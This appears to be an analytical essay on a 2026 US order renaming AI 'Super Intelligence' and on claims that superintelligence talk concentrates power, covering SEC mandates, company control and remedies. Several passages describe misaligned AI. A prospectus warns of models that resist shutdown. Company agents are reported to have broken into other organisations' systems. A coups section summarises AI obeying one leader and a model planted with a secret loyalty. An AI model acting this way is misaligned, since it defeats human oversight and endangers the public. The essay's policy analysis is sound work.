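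Among executives, Elon Musk went furthest by renaming SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI. Mark Zuckerberg and Jensen Huang have also used the new term, and Marc Benioff of Salesforce supports it. The heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept saying "AI" on their earnings calls. All of these executives' companies want something from the government, so that alone does not explain who adopted the term. Zuckerberg's use of it is weak evidence that the order changed anyone's vocabulary, because he had named Meta's laboratories after superintelligence more than a year earlier.

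California rejected the name within a day. Governor Gavin Newsom ordered the agencies under his authority to keep using "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" whatever the federal government calls it, according to Hindustan Times' *California Governor Gavin Newsom keeps ‘artificial intelligence’ name unchanged*. His office described this as "declaring the obvious" in *California’s nation-leading AI framework just got stronger* (2026). The order in effect bars those agencies from calling AI "Super Intelligence", but they could still write about superintelligence in Bostrom's sense.

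On 25 September, after a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, the American government announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and said that both sides had agreed to the term. China's statement the next day, reported by The Express Tribune, called the same talks the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Beijing was diplomatic about the new term, saying only that it valued Washington's use of it. The two governments will evidently hold the same meetings under different names, which may do no harm as long as they discuss existing systems. If they ever negotiate limits on superintelligence, both sides will need to be clear about which meaning the Americans intend.

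### Can the SEC make companies use it?

On 28 November Trump complained that the Fox News presenter Shannon Bream kept saying "artificial". He added that Paul Atkins, chairman of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), "will soon be making that term mandatory", referring to "Super Intelligence". The SEC regulates what listed companies tell investors and has no authority over the words television presenters use.

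According to *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026), a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, the commission could issue guidance, or its staff could question companies that use the old term in their filings. The commission also has statutory power to define terms and to treat a similar, confusing term as misleading. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking, including an analysis of the cost to companies. Companies could also sue, arguing that the government was compelling their speech.

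Companies that resist the new name would have a good precedent. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that the SEC could not make companies state that their products had not been found to be free of minerals that finance war in and around Congo. William Birdthistle, a former head of the SEC's investment management division, said that even the agency's full powers would not be enough to enforce the new name, according to 72news.ru. The site says the term is more likely to become a test of loyalty, and reports that a lawyer nominated to the SEC corrected his terminology during his Senate hearing.

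The SEC had announced no formal change by 29 November. On 3 December its chief accountant published a statement on "Responsible Use of Super Intelligence in Financial Reporting", according to Newsroom America's *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence* (2026). The executive order already tells agencies to use the term, so the statement's title is poor evidence that companies will have to use it too.

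A mandate could make company filings less informative. Anthropic warns investors in its prospectus about models that resist shutdown, while most listed companies mention AI for more routine reasons, such as software that sorts invoices. If all of them had to write "Super Intelligence", investors would have to read further to find out which kind of risk a company meant.

### Reasons and objections

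Trump's main argument is that the old name is inaccurate. He said before the signing that the technology is not artificial, according to Indian Defense News' *Trump Declares AI 'Super Intelligence' in Official US Rebrand* (2026). This argument is weak because "artificial" means made by people, and people make these systems. The order gives a different reason, that today's systems "far exceed what was envisioned" when scientists first used the term. Today's systems do far exceed what those scientists built, but probably not what they imagined. In the 1955 proposal that introduced the term, John McCarthy, Marvin Minsky and two colleagues conjectured that a machine could simulate every feature of intelligence, and they listed self-improvement among the topics to study.

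The White House spokeswoman Liz Huston gave a more candid reason, saying that the name should reflect the technology's "full promise and opportunities". A government may reasonably choose words that promote an industry it favours. Hindustan Times and Bloomberg both describe the renaming as an attempt to improve AI's reputation. A Quinnipiac University poll had found that 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails on AI and 73 per cent would oppose a new data centre in their community. "Super Intelligence" was a strange choice of name if the aim was to reassure people, given the polls on smarter-than-human AI.

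Newsom objected that a new name cannot distract people from the government's failure to act on known safety risks. In *Can Trump force Americans to call AI 'super intelligence'?*, the free-speech group FIRE accepts that a government can set the wording of its own documents but argues that it cannot impose a value judgement about a technology on companies or the press. Some conservatives agreed, including Brit Hume of Fox News and the radio host Erick Erickson, who called the change "newspeak". Mondaq raises the practical concern that federal documents will use different terminology from the state laws, international standards and company compliance programmes that still refer to AI.

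Bream kept using "AI" and told viewers that whatever people call it, "the questions are still the same". That is true of questions about data centres, policing and medicine, which her programme discussed, but less true of whether to ban superintelligence, because the answer depends on which meaning of the word the listener has in mind.

### How to measure the effect of the name

The recorded effects so far are mostly changes in wording. The order provides no new money, so any effect on budgets would have to come from later decisions by agencies and Congress. Analysts could compare the president's next annual budget request, due early in 2027, with the last one before the order.

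Simply counting mentions of "super intelligence" in federal documents would mislead researchers. The number must have risen sharply after 29 September, because agencies had orders to use the term. Researchers would first have to replace the old and new names with the same neutral symbol, then check whether the rest of the text had changed, for instance whether agencies now called more often for research proposals on systems that surpass people.

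She would also need funders that the order does not bind, such as private foundations or European research councils, to show what would have happened anyway. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the share of federal calls asking for such systems rose from 10 per cent in the year before the order to 18 per cent in the year after, while the share among the other funders rose from 10 to 15 per cent. The difference is

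(18 − 10) − (15 − 10) = 3 percentage points

so most of the federal increase would reflect a general trend, such as better models. Even the remaining 3 points might not come from the name. The accord, the Super Intelligence Force and the midterm elections all arrived within about five weeks of the order and affected American agencies more than European ones. Federal programmes that keep "artificial intelligence" in their names because Congress put it there would make a closer comparison, since they went through the same autumn.

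Public understanding is easier to test, because researchers can assign the name at random. They could describe the hospital's appointment program to two groups in the same words, calling it AI for one and Super Intelligence for the other, and ask each group whether the program is smarter than a person and whether the government should prohibit it. Experiments with milder labels have found that names affect trust. Researchers should also tell a third group that the president prefers the new name, since by now some Americans will like or dislike it because of him.

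## Who decides: the charge that the talk concentrates power

Trump's order settled what federal agencies call AI, but it gave them no new say over which systems companies build or how quickly. Some critics think that talk of superintelligence helps to explain why companies have so much of that say themselves. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

1. Companies present superintelligence as inevitable, so people stop asking whether anyone should build it.
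2. Companies also present it as something that only its builders understand.
3. Governments therefore ask the builders how to govern it.
4. Building it costs so much that hardly anyone else can take part.

*The Politics Of Superintelligence*, an essay by O'Sullivan published in the magazine Noema in December 2025, makes the full argument that this talk concentrates power. O'Sullivan studies technology and culture at University College Cork. *AI's False Gods*, the opening chapter of the AI Now Institute's *Artificial Power* (Brennan, Kak and Myers West, 2025), makes a similar argument with more attention to markets. *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025) summarises a 2024 paper of the same name by the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres, who trace the goal of AGI to a group of ideologies among its founders and donors. The journalist Karen Hao, in *Empire of AI*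 (2025), compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires, which took land and labour while claiming to bring progress.

Power over AI could be concentrated even if talk of artificial general intelligence and superintelligence had no effect, so it matters which parts of the argument depend on that talk.

### Inevitability

AI Now describes a "veneer of inevitability", the idea that if one company doesn't achieve AGI, another will. This makes restraint by any single company look pointless and gives governments an excuse to do nothing about the systems already in use. O'Sullivan adds that the race with China makes restraint look unpatriotic. He thinks executives who say nobody can stop progress mean that nobody can stop them.

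The claim that somebody else will build AGI can come true because companies believe it. Suppose five companies would each rather stop than race, provided the other four stop too. All five will continue if each expects the others to continue, and all five will stop if each expects the others to stop, so either expectation would prove correct.

The public does not seem to have accepted that superintelligence is inevitable, though. Majorities in several polls want to prohibit it, which suggests they think it can be stopped. The Associated Press reports that 64 per cent of Americans in a September 2026 poll thought AI was developing too fast. It also describes a new group, Irreplaceable, which is spending at least a million dollars on a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Specialists may be more likely to believe in inevitability.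 In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, about half of AI researchers agreed that AGI is inevitable.

O'Sullivan goes further and says the prophecy is self-fulfilling, because it attracts money and staff that other kinds of AI then lack. But in the 1980s the Reagan administration spent about a billion dollars on the Strategic Computing Initiative, which promised general advances in AI and drew on fears of Japanese dominance, and the programme failed even on its own terms. AI Now cites the failure as a warning against relying on ever more computing power. The failure also shows that a government can believe and fund a promise without making it come true.

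Another way to resist claims that superintelligence is inevitable is to redefine the term. Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025) reports a talk by Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, who holds that superintelligence is collective and has existed for thousands of years. If he is right, people already live within a superintelligence, and AI companies should not be the only ones to decide how to improve it. But his definition will do little to reassure someone who fears a machine that can outwit everyone.

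### Who counts as an expert

O'Sullivan writes that executives who warn about their own products have made themselves "humanity's reluctant guardians". AI Now complains more broadly that, because AGI could supposedly do anything, the people building it seem qualified to talk about everything, including medicine and education. Nurses who know how a ward works, or parents who object to facial recognition in classrooms, have to fight for a say in decisions about their own hospitals and schools.

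The builders do know some things about their models that outsiders don't, partly because they keep them secret. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual compilation of data on the field, counts 95 notable AI models from 2025. Developers withheld the training code for 80 of them and made it open source for four. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of several of their largest models, or how much data they trained them on. Without this information, outside researchers can't reproduce the results or check many of the safety claims.

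Companies would keep these secrets even without talk of superintelligence, because competitors would copy them. Fear of dangerous AI gives them a second reason, and Anthropic cited both reasons when it removed evidence from METR's review.

Companies also employ a large share of the people who could check them. In *The growing influence of industry in AI research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson report that almost 70 per cent of new AI PhDs took jobs in industry in 2020, up from 21 per cent in 2004. Hao argues that by hiring and funding so many researchers, the companies influence what anyone learns about AI, much as oil companies would influence climate science if they employed most climate scientists.

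O'Sullivan answers that most of the important questions are about values. Citizens do not need to understand backpropagation, the algorithm that trains neural networks, to decide whether the police should use software to predict crime. That seems right for policing. The argument works less well for a question such as whether a new model could help somebody make a pathogen, where voters need facts that only a few people can supply. That knowledge is a good reason to consult the people who build the models, but it doesn't entitle them to decide.

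### Seventeen days in September

On 12 September 2026, Dario Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", proposing how the industry could slow AI down. On 23 September, he and Sam Altman briefed the UN Security Council on AI's dangers, the Associated Press reported. On 29 September, both men and the heads of four other companies signed the voluntary accord with President Trump on how AI companies should police themselves.

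This is good evidence that governments consult the people who build AI, but weaker evidence that talk of superintelligence is the reason. Presidents have always invited the heads of large industries to the White House. Jensen Huang, who also signed, runs the world's leading AI chip company and would surely have been welcome whatever he thought about superintelligence. It is more unusual for a software executive to address the Security Council, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents had broken into other organisations' systems that year, so diplomats had reason to question the two men even if they ignored every forecast.

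The UN Security Council has heard from researchers outside AI companies as well as from the companies themselves. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both spoke to it in July 2023.

Some executives also did not get everything they had asked for, despite their access to officials. That autumn, the Associated Press reports, many AI leaders said governments could play a crucial role in supervising AI development. Trump preferred self-policing, and the accord reflected that. It isn't clear how much supervision the companies would have accepted. In Congress, Senator Sanders proposed to ban what the companies were building, and Senator Elizabeth Warren argued that technology billionaires can't reliably police themselves.

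Critics also point to a less visible form of influence, the funding of congressional fellowships. Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, interviewed four scholars who had written about AI and power for the journal First Monday. One of them, Jacob Metcalf, said that non-profits linked to effective altruism and longtermism spend $10 million a year on fellowships in Congress. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and many of its members worry about superintelligence. O'Sullivan also attributes the spread of the idea to a movement with money and access. But the movement is not the same as the AI companies, and many of the people it has placed in government want stricter limits on them. Its influence could give a few philanthropists too much say without giving the companies more power.

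### The cost of taking part

Industry clearly dominates the most capable AI. According to Stanford HAI, companies produced 87 of the 95 notable models of 2025, universities produced one, and the two collaborated on five. OpenAI, Google and Alibaba alone accounted for 42. Epoch AI, which supplied the data, chooses the models by hand, so the exact shares depend on its judgement, but no reasonable selection would make universities look like serious competitors.

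Hardware is even more concentrated. Nvidia's chips provide more than 60 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip.

TSMC came to dominate advanced chipmaking without promising superintelligence. Its position comes from the enormous cost and difficulty of making the chips. If expense can reduce that industry to one manufacturer, it could plausibly reduce the number of frontier AI developers to a handful, even without talk of superintelligence.

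The timing also suggests that talk of AGI was not the main cause. Ahmed and his co-authors found that industry's share of the largest AI models rose from 11 per cent in 2010 to 96 per cent in 2021, before ChatGPT was released and before most politicians had heard of AGI. They also found that US government agencies outside defence spent about $1.5 billion on AI in 2021, while industry spent more than $340 billion worldwide. The talk may still have contributed. DeepMind and OpenAI, which both set out to build AGI, were among the organisations making models larger in those years, and investors who believed in AGI paid for some of the computing that priced universities out.

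AI Now objects that relying on scale was a choice, citing DeepSeek, whose R1 model came close to the best American models in early 2025 with far less computing power. A newer example is OLMo 3.1 Think, from the non-profit Allen Institute for AI. xAI's Grok 4 has nearly 90 times as many parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), yet Stanford HAI reports that the two perform comparably on several benchmarks, thanks to more careful selection of OLMo's training data.

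These models show that outsiders can follow the leaders cheaply. But the most expensive models still tend to reach new abilities first, so this isn't evidence that outsiders can decide where the field goes next. The leaders can also use the same savings. When DeepSeek's methods became known, Microsoft's Satya Nadella predicted that more efficient AI would lead to far more demand for it.

### Who has the last word inside the companies

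If a few companies decide how advanced AI develops, it matters who controls them.

| Company | Who has final control | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | A non-profit foundation, which has appointed the company's board since the restructuring of October 2025 | At the start, nearly the same people sat on both boards |
| Anthropic | Seven co-founders, with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters | A separate trust elects four of the seven directors |
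| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg, with about 60 per cent of the votes | Other shareholders cannot outvote him |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public; Ilya Sutskever is chief executive | Not public |

Anthropic's arrangement is the most elaborate. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* reports that the co-founders jointly hold one special share and decide by majority how to vote it. Four co-founders who agree can therefore outvote everyone else on most shareholder votes. Each share sold in the public offering carries one vote, and International Business Times' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns of Uninsurable Catastrophic AI Incident* adds that the shares held mainly by strategic partners have almost no voting rights.

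The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose five trustees have no financial interest in the company, is the check on the founders. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, its chair is Neil Shah, who comes from global health. Since the trust elects most of the directors, it could in principle install a board that would dismiss Amodei. But thezvi reads the prospectus as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them, and doubts that the trust is much of an AI safety body. If fewer than three founders remain for 90 consecutive days, a 450-day transition begins, after which the special share that gives them control disappears.

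Anthropic justifies its founders' votes by telling investors that the founders are "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". This is close to a legal version of the claim that only the builders can be trusted with the technology, and it is the most direct evidence that such talk helps to justify control. Still, founders of technology companies often keep control without such talk. Zuckerberg already had most of the votes when Facebook, then a social network company, listed its shares in 2012.

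Critics who blame profit should also see some merit in protecting directors from shareholders, because a board that investors can't remove is free to delay a profitable model it thinks is dangerous. This protection reduces investors' power but doesn't give the public any.

Formal control of a company can give little actual power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board used its legal authority to dismiss Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, Microsoft offered to hire them, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had removed him left the board. Anthropic's trustees would have to take the same kind of pressure into account, because controlling the company would be of little use if its staff and cloud suppliers left.

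### Profit or belief?

O'Sullivan takes the events at OpenAI as proof that "it was about profit", since employees who had joined to save humanity followed the man who could make them rich, and Microsoft protected its investment. But in Hendrix's interview, Torres says that profit is at most half the explanation, because it explains why Google and Microsoft invested in AGI companies but not why anyone founded them. Torres attributes their founding to the "TESCREAL" ideologies (transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism). Most of these include the hope of a future in which technology transforms or replaces human beings. Hao, who interviewed many people at OpenAI, describes sincere belief in AGI alongside ambition and rivalry, and treats both as real motives.

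The early history fits Torres better. DeepMind's founders wanted to build AGI when there was no obvious way to make money from it, and OpenAI warned its first investors to think of their money as something like a donation. The events of 2023 fit either account. Employees stood to gain from a planned share sale. But the board had given them almost no explanation for dismissing Altman, so employees who believed in the mission might have thought the directors were endangering it.

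Executives' motives for talking about superintelligence affect which remedies might work. If they do it because it is profitable, they should do it less when it stops being profitable, and fines or taxes could change their behaviour. People who believe they are making the most important decision in history will be harder to influence, and they may think they have a duty to control it themselves.

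Gebru and Torres also argue that the TESCREAL ideologies descend from eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who has children, and that its discriminatory attitudes persist among people who want to build AGI. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, describes the result as systems that "centralize power" while their makers use talk of safety to avoid accountability. The ancestry is the least useful part of the case for judging who holds power now, because an idea's origins do not determine its effects. Gebru and Torres accept that many people who work on AGI do not hold these views.

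### Using AI to seize power

A separate worry, which Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar set out in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), is that the technology itself could let a few people take control of a country. Seizing power has always required the help of many people, and soldiers, police and officials can refuse. If AI could do their work, a leader would no longer need their consent. Gubrud's 1997 warning about replacing soldiers with machines rested on a similar thought, that people sometimes refuse to fight.

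The fewer people a plot needs, the less likely it is that one of them will refuse or inform on the others. Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each has a 1 per cent chance of doing so. The chance that nobody does is 0.99 to the power of 1,000, or about 1 in 23,000. If AI reduces the number of people needed to ten, that chance rises to about 90 per cent.

Davidson and his co-authors describe several ways this could happen. A head of state could replace officials with AI systems that obey him personally. Someone at a developer could give a model a secret loyalty that would persist after armies and ministries started using it. Or a small group could reserve the most capable systems for its own use, which would give it an advantage over everyone else in hacking, strategy and weapon design.

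O'Sullivan's charge and this one rest on nearly opposite assumptions, though they can sound alike. He thinks the talk of superintelligence gives a few people power today, whether or not it is ever built. The coup scenarios require AI capable enough to replace most of a government's staff, so anyone who worries about them has to take at least some of the talk seriously. O'Sullivan would have legislators spend less time on hypothetical machines, while Davidson and his co-authors want institutions to prepare for them now, for instance by testing models for hidden loyalties and making sure that no single group has sole access to the best ones.

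A person can hold both views. AI Now argues that power is already concentrating and would concentrate further if anyone achieved AGI. Carvalho (2025), an Oxford economist, thinks in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* that fear of malicious superintelligence has overshadowed the political and economic risks, a view similar to O'Sullivan's. But Carvalho also thinks that AI could have effects unlike those of earlier automation, because it can replace mental work and spread across the world very quickly.

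### When insiders ask for limits

Many people who fear extinction have asked for more public debate, although O'Sullivan expects them to regard it as a luxury. The Statement on Superintelligence makes public support a condition for building the technology. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist, told the Associated Press that the companies are in effect playing Russian roulette, since they admit that success could end human life. He uses the executives' warnings as a reason to take the decision away from them. People who fear superintelligence also commonly call for two measures that O'Sullivan proposes, requiring developers to prove a system safe before releasing it and having countries agree limits on the most dangerous research.

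People inside the industry have also asked for outside limits, in the open letter "Pacing the Frontier" and in Amodei's essay. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes the essay's central claim that an extra year or two for alignment research before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to the news agency ANI, Amodei proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic immediately committed to having the evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same.

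This is strange behaviour for somebody who talks about superintelligence to escape oversight. A slowdown can benefit whoever is ahead when it starts, but on-site evaluators are an inconvenience.

Critics reply that the insiders still set the terms. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as saying that the company will accept evaluators even if other companies don't, but will slow down only if the rest of the industry does. On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei seemed to promise more. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying that the company would take "as long as is necessary to have confidence" that its systems are safe. He did not say that anyone outside Anthropic would have to share that confidence.

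Amodei also promised that Anthropic would not bend to "business or political pressure", by which he probably meant pressure to go faster. But if the company can ignore a president who pushes it to go recklessly fast, it can also ignore one who urges caution, and voters can't replace the company's leaders as they can a president.

In its review of Anthropic, for example, METR published a finding that the company might not have chosen to publish, but Anthropic had the final say over how much of the supporting evidence to include. An evaluator that a company can dismiss has to be careful about what it insists on, and no evaluator has the authority to stop a release.

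The critics' argument risks becoming impossible to refute, because they can say a company is protecting its power when it opposes regulation and shaping the rules to suit itself when it requests them. It would be fairer to judge companies by whether they support a specific law that lets the government choose who evaluates a model, publish the findings and block the model. A company that lobbied for such a law, and kept lobbying when it applied to its own next release, would be hard to accuse of just trying to placate its critics.

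### Remedies

The proposed remedies attack different parts of the argument.

| Remedy | What it would change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Plural research goals | Make other kinds of AI look possible, so that superintelligence looks less inevitable | Investors who want AGI can go on paying for it |
| Outside evaluators with legal powers | End the builders' near-monopoly on knowledge of their systems | Many qualified people have worked for the companies |
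| Citizens' assemblies | Give governments someone else to ask | Governments can ignore the answer |
| Public compute | Lower the cost of taking part | Too expensive to match the largest companies |

O'Sullivan wants the public, or cooperatives, to own important computing resources, but the sums involved are discouraging. The four largest technology investors planned to spend about $725 billion in 2026. A public system that cost 1 per cent of that would take $7.25 billion, nearly five times what US civilian agencies spent on AI in 2021. It would let universities examine large models and train smaller ones, which would help to reduce the builders' advantage in knowledge, but universities still could not compete with the builders. AI Now calls public investment in AI infrastructure a hedge at best and at worst a subsidy for the companies' own risky bets. Much of the money would also go to Nvidia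 and TSMC.

Evaluators would cost far less. The audits that Nat Purser's institute wants would resemble the financial audits that listed companies undergo. Financial auditing has a known flaw, which is that companies choose and pay their own auditors, who then have a reason not to upset them. A regulator that assigned the evaluators and paid them from an industry levy would avoid most of this problem.

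Citizens' assemblies suit questions about values. In 2016, Ireland convened 99 randomly chosen citizens to consider, among other things, its constitutional ban on abortion. They heard from doctors, lawyers and campaigners, and recommended a change. The assembly mattered because a referendum followed in 2018, in which about two-thirds of voters approved changing the ban. O'Sullivan would give assemblies real authority over whether a town uses facial recognition or predictive policing, which seems workable. Deciding whether a company trains its next model would be harder, since even an assembly in the company's home state could settle that only if a legislature had agreed in advance to act on its decision.

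Blili-Hamelin and colleagues call for many research goals, and the most practical version of this is Gebru and Torres's proposal to build systems with a defined purpose. Nobody can design a full set of tests for a machine that is supposed to do everything. In Hendrix's interview, Jenna Burrell gives the example of AI that only diagnoses disease, which engineers can test and control in the usual way. Hao describes Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand that built Māori speech recognition from recordings that speakers gave for the purpose. O'Sullivan mentions unions that have negotiated rules on software that manages workers. All of these give people some control over the AI that affects them, though none would slow down a company trying to build superintelligence.

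Moving control from companies to a government would not by itself resolve the worry about coups, since a head of state might attempt one. If public compute ever grew large enough to train the most capable models, Davidson and his co-authors' reasoning would support dividing access among the legislature, the courts, universities and independent evaluators, so that no president could use it alone.
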